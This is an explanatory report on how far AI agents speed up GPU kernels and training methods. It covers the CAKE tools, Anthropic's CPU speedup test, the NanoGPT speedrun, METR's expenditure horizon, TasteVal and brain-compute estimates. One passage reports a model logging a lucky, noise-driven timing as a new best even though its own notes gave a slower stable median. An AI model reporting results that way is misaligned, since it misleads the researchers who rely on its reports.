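By 2026, companies were running agents on many kernels at once. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a team of agents work on 235 kernel problems for three weeks without supervision. The agents wrote kernels from scratch for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and achieved an average speedup of 38%. Cursor describes the problems as a long tail, which suggests experts had not had time to tune many of them.

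The most detailed evidence comes from *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University. *CAKE* introduces a programming language and a set of checking tools for AI agents. These are meant to help agents find out why a kernel is failing, since ordinary tests give them very little information about the cause.

In a fast kernel, one group of threads loads data into on-chip memory while another multiplies the data that has already arrived. If the second group starts too early, it multiplies invalid data, and if each group waits for the other, the kernel hangs. An agent that writes CUDA directly gets only a wrong answer or a frozen program as feedback on these errors, and only a running time when the kernel is slow.

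In CAKE's language, the agent has to state which threads do which job, where each piece of data is stored and which signal allows the next step to begin. The tools can then check the plan before the program runs and point to the faulty step. A model of the hardware estimates how fast each candidate will be, so the agent runs only the promising ones on a GPU. When the same kind of failure recurs, agents add a new rule to the checker, and people approve the change.

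To measure how much this helps, Ye and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the same kernel both with CAKE and directly in CUDA. The kernel performs one step of k-means clustering, a method for sorting vectors into groups. It finds the nearest of 1,024 group centres for each vector, and most of that computation is one large matrix multiplication. The agent had a task description and a correctness test but could not read any existing low-level kernel for the task.

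Each method had three runs, each with a budget of 80 million tokens. The table shows the speed of each run's best kernel on a B200, relative to an existing tuned kernel.

| Method | Slowest run | Median run | Fastest run | Median working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | 1.041× | 1.144× | 1.205× | 1.9 hours |
| CUDA directly | 0.852× | 0.928× | 1.151× | 3.7 hours |

All three CAKE runs beat the tuned kernel, but only one of the three CUDA runs did. Since all six runs used the same model, better tools probably account for much of the difference. However, each method had only three runs, and the fastest CUDA run did slightly better than the median CAKE run.

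The tuned kernel also left a lot of room for improvement. The matrix multiplication takes 550 billion operations, which a B200 could perform in 0.24 milliseconds at its 16-bit peak. The tuned kernel took 0.938 milliseconds, so it ran at 26% of the peak, and the median CAKE kernel ran at about 30%. The kernel may never get close to the peak, because it has to compare all the distances on the slower ordinary units. But FlashAttention-4 also does a lot of work outside the matrix units, and it reaches 71%.

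### New operations and mature kernels

Agents gained most on operations that experts had worked on for less time. Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention published in 2025, carries a running state from one chunk of text to the next instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Its developers provide an official kernel, which the agents could time but not read. The agents' kernel for processing a prompt was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official one over six input sizes. Ye and colleagues found that its outputs matched exactly in their correctness tests, and they also ran it in a complete system serving the Kimi K3 model.

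Ye and colleagues then tested the agents on eleven kernels that experts had already heavily optimized, this time letting the agents read the existing code. Ten of the agents' kernels matched or beat the originals, and the eleventh reached 96.5% of the original's speed. The median gain was about 4%. The table shows some of these results alongside those for Kimi Delta Attention. DeepGEMM is DeepSeek's library for matrix multiplication, and CUTLASS and FlashInfer are widely used kernel libraries.

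| Operation | Existing kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, forward pass | FlashAttention-4 | 1.005× |
| Attention, backward pass | FlashAttention-4 | 1.05× |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | DeepGEMM | 1.04× |
| Matrix multiplication for many experts | DeepGEMM | 1.02× |
| Kimi Delta Attention, generating text | FlashInfer | 1.14× |
| DeepSeek-V3 attention, generating text | CUTLASS | 1.22× |
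| Choosing tokens for sparse attention, 8-bit | DeepGEMM | 1.27× |
| Kimi Delta Attention, processing a prompt | official kernel | 2.05× |

The first four operations matter most for training, and their gains range from 0.5% to 5%. The agents left room for improvement on the forward pass. The September 2026 kernel by Stashuk and colleagues was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 on unmasked attention, partly because it used coarser arithmetic, and removing its remaining idle cycles would add another 3.7%. The agents gained more on the backward pass, which leaves the matrix units idle for longer, but they achieved only a small part of the speedup that perfect scheduling would give. Ye and colleagues say that the largest gains in this group, on the kernels that choose tokens for sparse attention, came from optimizations that the original code lacked.

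Gains this small are also easy to confuse with noise. In April 2026, Anthropic described an optimization job in which its model Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most with identical code. The model recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had written in its notes that the stable median was about 7.58. The difference is 1.4%, about three times the agents' gain on FlashAttention-4's forward pass.

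Matching a mature kernel can still be useful when the chip changes. According to the KernelBench paper, the first FlashAttention appeared five years after the transformer, and a version suited to the H100's generation of chips came two years after those chips were released. CAKE's agents rewrote a large mixture-of-experts kernel for Blackwell, starting from a version for the H100's generation. If agents can do this routinely, developers will spend less of a new chip's life waiting for good software. Utilization would return to its previous level sooner, but its limit wouldn't rise.

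A kernel that is fast for one input size also has to work for others before a library can adopt it. Ye and colleagues treat this as a separate stage, in which agents build several versions of a kernel and a rule for choosing among them. One attempt to speed up small matrix multiplications at first made one of the four sizes 6% slower, but more work turned that into a 2% gain. For k-means and nearest-neighbour search, the finished sets of kernels averaged between 1.42 and 2.12 times the speed of existing code across 434 input sizes. These operations are not central to training language models, and experts have put much less work into them than into attention.

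Ye and colleagues submitted four of the improvements to FlashInfer, a library many developers use to run language models. Two are for Kimi Delta Attention, one is for small matrix multiplications, and one is the mixture-of-experts kernel. The agents' code compiles to ordinary CUDA, so FlashInfer users would not need CAKE. All four speed up running a model, but training also needs a backward pass.

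### Seventy times faster on a CPU

Much larger speedups come from a test that Anthropic has repeated on many of its models. Each model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It can time its changes and try again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

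In November 2025, Anthropic described the task behind the 52-fold speedup as optimizing a program that trains a small language model on a CPU, an ordinary processor, rather than a GPU. The speedup is relative to the starting code, which experts had not tuned. An expert's reference solution was four times as fast as that code. A 52-fold speedup would be impossible for a well-run GPU cluster. Even on a GB300, a run at 40% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic could become at most 15 times as fast.

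The hardware limit on the speedup therefore depends on how much of the CPU's capacity the starting code uses. Suppose a CPU has 16 cores and each can process eight numbers at once. A program that runs on one core and processes one number at a time uses 1/128 of the CPU's capacity, so using the rest could make it up to 128 times as fast. If the starting code in Anthropic's test did no unnecessary calculations, a 52-fold speedup means it used less than 2% of the CPU's capacity. If it did some, removing them would have raised the speedup further. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and is not a real-world training speedup.

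Comparisons between models are more informative because all the models start from the same code. These comparisons were also flawed until June 2026, when Anthropic found that attempts had run on different types of CPU. It repeated the test on a single type, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | First tested | Average speedup when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4.0× |
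| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 60.8× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 69.6× |

The older scores are less reliable. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 51.9 for Mythos Preview in April but listed it as 42.4 in its June comparison. The trend is still clear either way, with the average speedup growing about 18-fold in just over a year.

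The last gain in the table, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, is only 14%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 is only moderately more capable. Alternatively, the models may be running out of inefficiencies to remove. If the best possible program were 100 times as fast as the starting code, even a far more capable model could improve on Mythos 5 by less than half. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

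As in METR's study, a low score can reflect a model's effort as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a speedup of only 32.6, compared with 50.7 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, but it usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements.

In a separate Anthropic test, models speed up a single kernel. Mythos 5's best attempt made the kernel 431 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about an hour to make it 4 times as fast, eight hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times. By these estimates, the four working days after the first add a factor of only 1.5. A speedup in the hundreds therefore reflects how slow the starting kernel was more than it reflects the skilled work of the last hours, which is the work that matters for code that is already good.

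Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to judge whether its models could automate AI research, since recent models have passed the highest human marks on most of them. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the company did not run them. METR instead tried the model on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants can improve both the kernels and the learning method. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models specifically for such tasks. METR also found the model especially good at tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback, which describes kernel writing well.

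### From a faster kernel to a faster system

Amdahl's law limits how much a faster kernel can speed up the whole system, just as it limited the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic. AlphaEvolve made one kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so that kernel must have taken about 5% of the original training time. Even if the kernel had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

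CAKE's kernel for small matrix multiplications also sped up the whole model much less than it sped up the multiplications themselves. These multiplications involve only a few rows and are common when a model generates text. The new kernel took 18–23% less time than FlashInfer's, which makes it 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Ye and colleagues also measured how much text an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters could generate for 128 simultaneous requests. On one GPU, output rose by at most 7.6%. Amdahl's law predicts this gain if the old kernel took between 31% and 39% of the time.

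The gain was too small to distinguish from noise when the model was spread over four GPUs. Exchanging data between GPUs takes time that the new kernel can't reduce, so the kernel probably accounted for a smaller share of the total time.

The way engineers time a kernel can also make its gain look larger. For the mixture-of-experts kernel, Ye and colleagues report two sets of speedups over an Nvidia-derived version in FlashInfer:

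| Measurement | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| From the program's call to the finished result | 6.2× | 4.0× |
| Time on the GPU | 1.22× | 1.17× |

The older version launches five separate pieces of work on the GPU, with gaps between them. CAKE's version clears the output and then does the rest in one kernel. In the smaller test, the new version's work on the GPU took 82% as long as the old version's, but the overall speedup from call to result was 6.2-fold. The old version's total time was therefore at least five times its GPU work time, so at least 80% of the total was overhead.

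Both measurements are correct, but they apply to different uses. A program that calls the operation once and waits for the answer gets it about six times as fast. A large serving system can prepare its GPU work in advance, which hides much of the overhead even with the old kernel, so its gain would be closer to 1.2 times. The mixture-of-experts step is also only part of the model, so by Amdahl's law the gain for the whole model is smaller still.

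The measured gains on mature kernels would shorten a flagship training run only slightly. Suppose a run spends 50% of its time on 8-bit matrix multiplication, 10% on the backward pass of attention and 5% on the forward pass. With CAKE's speedups of 3.7%, 4.7% and 0.45% on these operations, the run would take about 2.3% less time. That would save about $2.3 million on a $100 million run, probably far more than the agents would cost, but it would shorten a 60-day run by only about 1.4 days.

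An experiment with a new design can gain more. If a new kind of layer takes 60% of the experiment's time and an agent doubles the layer's speed, the whole experiment runs about 1.4 times as fast. If the layer is a very slow prototype and the agent makes it ten times as fast, the experiment runs about 2.2 times as fast. Improving that layer alone can't speed up the experiment more than 2.5 times. To go further, the agent has to speed up the other 40%, such as loading data or saving checkpoints. Agents can do this too, and the training test scores them on speeding up the whole program rather than one kernel.

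Faster code also doesn't speed up the rest of the research process. When Anthropic's engineers began producing much more code with Claude's help, human code review became a bottleneck. Mythos 5 could make the test's training code about 70 times as fast, but in June 2026 Anthropic judged that AI assistance was still far from doubling the company's overall pace of progress. The speedup was mostly in engineering work, and much less in deciding what research to do.

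## What have AI systems achieved in improving learning methods?

AI systems have found many small ways for networks to learn more per operation, mostly by tuning and combining techniques people had already published. In the largest public test, an AI agent without internet access cut the steps needed to train a small language model by 17%, while human contestants had cut them by 21%. Some improvements found by AI also work on somewhat larger models, but no public result shows one improving the training run of a flagship language model.

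### Lion and a machine-made rule for games

Automated search for learning methods is older than AI agents. In 2023, Google researchers published Lion, an optimizer that came out of an evolutionary search. The search started from a short program for AdamW. It repeatedly altered lines of the program, trained small networks with each version and kept the versions that worked best. This took about 3,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The researchers then simplified the winning program to two lines:

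step direction = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

m_new = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here g is the latest correction from the backward pass, and m is a running average of earlier ones. AdamW takes larger steps for some parameters than for others. Lion uses only the sign, so every parameter moves the same distance, and it stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two.

Google reported that the Lion optimizer cut the compute for pretraining some image-recognition models by a factor of up to five. On language models, it roughly matched or slightly beat AdamW. Wen and colleagues later compared optimizers including Lion and found that none beat a well-tuned AdamW by more than about 1.4 times.

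In 2025, Google DeepMind automated the discovery of a reinforcement learning rule, which turns an agent's rewards into changes in its behaviour. The rule was a neural network. Many agents used it to learn 57 Atari video games, while DeepMind kept adjusting the network's parameters to make the agents score higher. The search used roughly 1,000 TPU cores for just under three days. The finished rule beat the best human-designed ones on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. This is good evidence that the rule transfers between tasks, but all the tasks were games, and training a language model is very different.

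### Autoresearch

Language models can search more freely because they can rewrite any part of a training program. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent experiments on one GPU with the training program from his nanochat project. The agent edits the program, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss improves. The method also works for systems tasks. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi adapted the instructions to a test of pure code speed, and the agent slightly beat the best published result for Claude Opus 4.5.

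Karpathy left an AI agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, including better optimizer settings and a missing scaling factor in attention. All of them also helped a 24-layer model, so the gains transferred, though only to a slightly larger scale. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on eight H100s from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup on code that people had already spent months tuning.

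The strongest later result on this task comes from a company called Recursive. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose the next experiment, running many lines of research at once. According to AI Engineer (2026), the system lowered the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the previous best result, and the system reached the same loss 1.3 times as fast.

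Part of Recursive's improvement came from lookup tables for pairs and triples of tokens, whose entries the network mixes into attention. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so the network gains parameters with few extra operations. The benefit may shrink in a large model, which has enough capacity to learn common token pairs without the tables. Because each autoresearch run has a fixed time limit, a faster kernel would also improve the score by letting the model train on more text.

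### What made the NanoGPT speedrun faster

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, is the best public record of progress that combines both kinds of gain. Contestants can change the network, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the training text or its order. The results therefore exclude gains from better data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress.

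The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.93 minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold speedup. *Modded-NanoGPT* lists 20 improvements over that period. The table groups them by kind and gives the product of the speedups in each group.

| Kind of change | Main examples | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | Tuned learning rate, the Muon optimizer, skip connections between layers | 3.9× |
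| Systems | Dividing Muon's work among the GPUs, a newer version of PyTorch, 16-bit intermediate results | 1.3× |
| Both in one record | A faster attention kernel with longer inputs, 8-bit arithmetic with a new learning-rate schedule | 2.9× |

Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, learning efficiency accounts for 50% of the progress, systems for 10%, and records that combine the two for 40%. Splitting that 40% evenly between the two gives a 6.7-fold speedup from learning efficiency and a 2.3-fold speedup from systems.

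Judged by token counts, learning improvements appear to account for an even larger share. The original program needed 10 billion tokens and the January 2025 one needed 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer. Tokens processed per second rose by only 12%. MFU, calculated at six operations per parameter per token, rose from about 35% to 39%. Some of the systems work only recovered speed lost to other changes. Muon, for example, needs extra computation at each step, and three records later the contestants divided that computation among the GPUs.

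Systems gains look much larger when measured from an older starting point. METR (2026) cites two analyses of progress since GPT-2's release in 2019, which put the gain in learning per operation at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or about 30 to 40 times over seven years. One puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707 times, so systems gains would account for a factor of roughly 15 to 25. The speedrun began with code that already used modern GPUs fairly well, so it had far less hardware inefficiency to remove.

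Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun slowed for several months at around three minutes, then resumed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in the autumn of 2025. By March 2026 it had fallen to 86 seconds. METR classified the first 77 records by how original they were. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. Invented ideas became more common after January 2025, when contestants had used up most of the ready-made techniques.

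### Which speedrun gains held at larger scale

Muon is the speedrun's best-known invention, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a small model with similar tuned settings took 10 minutes 15 seconds to reach the target with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a speedup of 1.7 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found a speedup of only about 1.1 times over a well-tuned AdamW.

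The whole program also lost some of its advantage when contestants enlarged it. In October 2024, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's level on a benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction. That is a 2.5-fold saving, whereas the small version was then at least 3.4 times as fast as its own baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, so the drop is only approximate. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that he had carried many speedrun improvements over to nanochat.

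### AI agents in the speedrun

In 2025, AI agents struggled even to repeat what people had already done in the contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave them 19 tasks, each of which supplied the program behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. Some versions included hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like that in a research paper. The agents often failed to recover the speedup even with detailed hints.

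The same test would be less informative today, because newer models' training data includes information about the speedrun. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. A fair test of whether a model can discover improvements has to start from a record recent enough that later improvements aren't in its training data.

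By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. Two of the systems improved kernels. A third improved learning efficiency by changing the learning-rate schedule and starting training on shorter sequences. The fourth made one hardware-efficiency change and one learning-efficiency change. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, but a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. One of the AI systems also discovered that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, and nobody had noticed.

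Recursive's system later cut the speedrun time by 2.8%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. AI Engineer describes this improvement as similar to or larger than recent human ones.

### Counting steps instead of seconds

One track of the speedrun measures learning separately from speed. It fixes the data, the network and the batch size, and contestants change the optimizer and its settings to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The track ignores how long each step takes, so a faster kernel doesn't help, and an optimizer that is slow to compute each step could still win.

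In Prime Intellect's two-week experiment in May 2026, AI agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents depended heavily on other people's work. Claude set its record with an optimizer that a contestant had just published, which it found only because a restart made it check the contest's web page again. In another phase, when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

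Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the company's later, larger test of 18 models, which had no internet access. Each run used eight H200s, and the longest lasted more than a week. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry at that time was claimed to need 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 17% |
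| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 2% |
| Best human entry | 2,600 | 21% |

Fable 5 made each step about 1.2 times as productive. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 8.7 days for its best run, which is at most about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $5,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If the gain held at the scale of a flagship training run, the method would easily pay for itself, but Prime Intellect is not confident that the gain would hold.

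Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best models ran their experiments more carefully. They tested borderline results on several random seeds and kept retesting ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that does nothing at first may help after other parts of the program have changed. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the program with single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one run, and Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

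### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed the "expenditure horizon" in July 2026 to compare agents with people. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR interviewed two leading speedrun contestants and used a language model to estimate the effort behind other entries. It concluded that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. It then gave six models the March 2026 record as a starting point and up to $10,000 each for tokens and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up in repeated testing. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, compared with $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

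The agents' returns fell quickly after that. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human work would buy about 4% at METR's rate. Opus's best change saved 0.6–0.8% by shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to long inputs. GPT-5.5 gained about 0.5% by averaging some parameters over time and 0.4% by loading data faster. The contest's maintainer praised these changes but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted only 50–60% of the total speedup. Some of the rest depended on stopping the moment the loss reached the target, which would be useless in an ordinary training run.

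The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% speedup costs $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The estimate of human costs excludes GPU time and most of the work behind the papers that contestants drew on. METR also did not count the roughly 500 hours that one contestant had spent thinking and talking about ideas. The agents probably cost more than necessary, because 70–90% of the money was spent on experiments that METR considers inefficient. A cheaper setup would lengthen the horizon, but METR doubts that it would lead to larger speedups.

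The method also compares agents working alone with people working alone. In practice, researchers use agents as assistants, and the two together could do better than either alone.

### Choosing experiments well

An automated researcher can also save compute by needing fewer experiments to find an improvement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and pretraining small language models. The model being tested designs each experiment and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100.

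Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model's score is

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed ÷ GPU time the model needed for the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could typically match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, which was mostly salary.

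Unlike the multipliers in earlier sections, which describe a method, this compute multiplier describes the search for one. Suppose an expert takes 40 GPU-hours to find an optimizer that needs 10% fewer operations. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 would find the same optimizer in about 17 GPU-hours, but it would still save only 10%. Choosing experiments better speeds up progress as long as there are more improvements to find, but it doesn't show how large those improvements are.

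TasteVal's two trends differ for a similar reason. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are getting much faster at reaching results that experts can reach, but their ability to go beyond those results is improving more slowly.

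The models' solutions also contained few new ideas. An AI judge classified 540 of them by originality and found that none had a major component absent from the published literature. None of the human solutions did either, and 92% of the human solutions used or combined known techniques without substantial changes. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent and develop a new method.

The tasks suit AI systems in other ways. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, whereas a method for a flagship run may look good in small experiments and fail at full scale. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, while the strongest experts measured the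 noise first. But in Prime Intellect's test, where the instructions gave an estimate of the noise, many agents checked it themselves.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test how well the researcher chooses one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with the papers that people in the same fields later published. The models were better at identifying a field's general directions than at proposing the specific approaches that researchers pursued, and overall they fell well short of the human communities. However, agreement with human researchers is a doubtful standard, since a good idea that nobody else has had would score badly.

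### What companies keep private

AI companies can run much larger experiments than these, but they publish very little about which learning methods their AI systems have found. Anthropic's published losses show that its models improved quickly in 2026, but not which improvements came from AI or how much each one reduced the compute needed. Its best-known internal test, in which models make a small training program run faster, has a fixed goal and provides little evidence of whether they can discover new ways to learn. Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, because competitors can copy a learning method as soon as they know how it works.

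Anthropic has described a project in which Claude agents, working largely on their own, developed a method for training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Although the project aimed to improve supervision rather than reduce training compute, it shows that much of a large gain in small experiments can disappear at production scale.

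Outside evaluators also have to rely on small tasks. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly accelerate Anthropic's research, one of its five tests was the limited-budget speedrun. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun, so a high score might partly result from such training.

The public record may also understate what AI contributes, because a contestant who gets an idea from a chatbot can submit it under their own name. METR could not tell how much people had guided the four AI-credited records, and it could not see the failed attempts or the compute behind them. Without that information, nobody can work out how much compute it took to find an improvement, including the failed attempts. The speedrun also uses a 124-million-parameter model, so it is unclear from its results whether an improvement would still work at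 the scale of a flagship run.

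## How far is today's learning from the human brain and from an ideal learner?

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 100 times as many operations to train as a human brain performs in about 30 years, if the usual estimate of the brain's speed is right. That estimate could easily be 100 times too high or too low, and the brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible. Mathematicians have described an ideal learner with a guaranteed limit on how much data it needs, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much computation it needs.

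### A lifetime of brain activity in FLOP

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he finds most plausible is based on counting the signals that neurons send one another. These signals pass through junctions called synapses, of which the brain has 10^14 to 10^15. Each synapse carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

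Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and gives a less than 10% chance that it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

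If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). A single H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take about as long to do the same amount of computation.

### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used this figure in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) to estimate how much AI software can still improve. The paper assumes that a future GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which implies about 10^29 FLOP of training. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would learn 10^5 times as efficiently.

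The estimate then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The extra part comes from a list of guesses in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime provides | 10–100,000 |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3–10 |
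| Better-quality material | 3–300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3–10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3–10 |

Multiplying the low values gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high values gives about 90 trillion, or 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains probably overlap.

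The guesses about the brain's constraints are based on how the brain works. Signals between neurons are slow, and each synapse adjusts itself using only what is happening nearby, while a neural network's backward pass computes a correction for every parameter at once. A network can also reuse the same parameters in many places, which a brain can't do. But chips have constraints too, such as slow memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

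The largest factor, for more data, has much weaker support. It relies on the Chinchilla rule, which calls for about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. If synapses count as parameters and a person takes in one piece of data per second, a brain has 10^14 parameters but receives only 10^9 pieces of data. By that rule, a much smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, in a calculation Forethought cites, puts the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

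This argument proves too much. The formula published with Chinchilla is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The brain's numbers give a loss of 2.94. The cheapest way to reach that loss is to train a network with about 250 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half as much as the $73 nanochat run. No such network performs like an adult. Either a second of experience teaches much more than a token does, or brains follow a different scaling law, a possibility that Forethought acknowledges. The result is also very sensitive to the counting. If a person takes in ten pieces of data per second instead of one, the saving on a 10^24 FLOP lifetime falls from a factor of about 80,000 to 1,200.

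The factor for better material has more support. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from six years of improvements in training text, which is within Forethought's range of 3 to 300. However, they compared collections of web text, while Forethought's factor is for material better than what people learn from. The last factor, coordination, covers how well many AI systems work together, which may be a real advantage but doesn't make a single network learn more per operation.

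Forethought's limit of twelve orders of magnitude also applies in only one direction. It means that a fixed amount of training compute could produce a model as capable as one that would take 10^12 times as much compute with today's methods. It doesn't mean that the compute needed for today's abilities could fall by the same factor. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by 10^12 leaves 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 can do in about a tenth of a second. That would be enough to train a network with 100 million parameters on about 170,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

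### The same sum with 2026 figures

Forethought's first step, from the model to the brain, assumes 10^29 FLOP for the model. Replacing that with 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, shrinks the gap from five orders of magnitude to less than two. If the guesses about improving on the brain stay the same, the midpoint of the total falls from 12 orders of magnitude to less than nine.

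The gap depends just as much on the brain's speed:

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in a billion seconds | Gap to a 10^26 run | Gap to a 10^29 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000× | 10,000,000× |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100× | 100,000× |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | none | 1,000× |

All three speeds fall within Carlsmith's plausible range, so a 10^26 run might already be as efficient as a brain or might be 10,000 times less efficient.

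In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5, one of the largest models, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27. The gap would then be 300-fold for Fable 5 and 1,500-fold for the next run.

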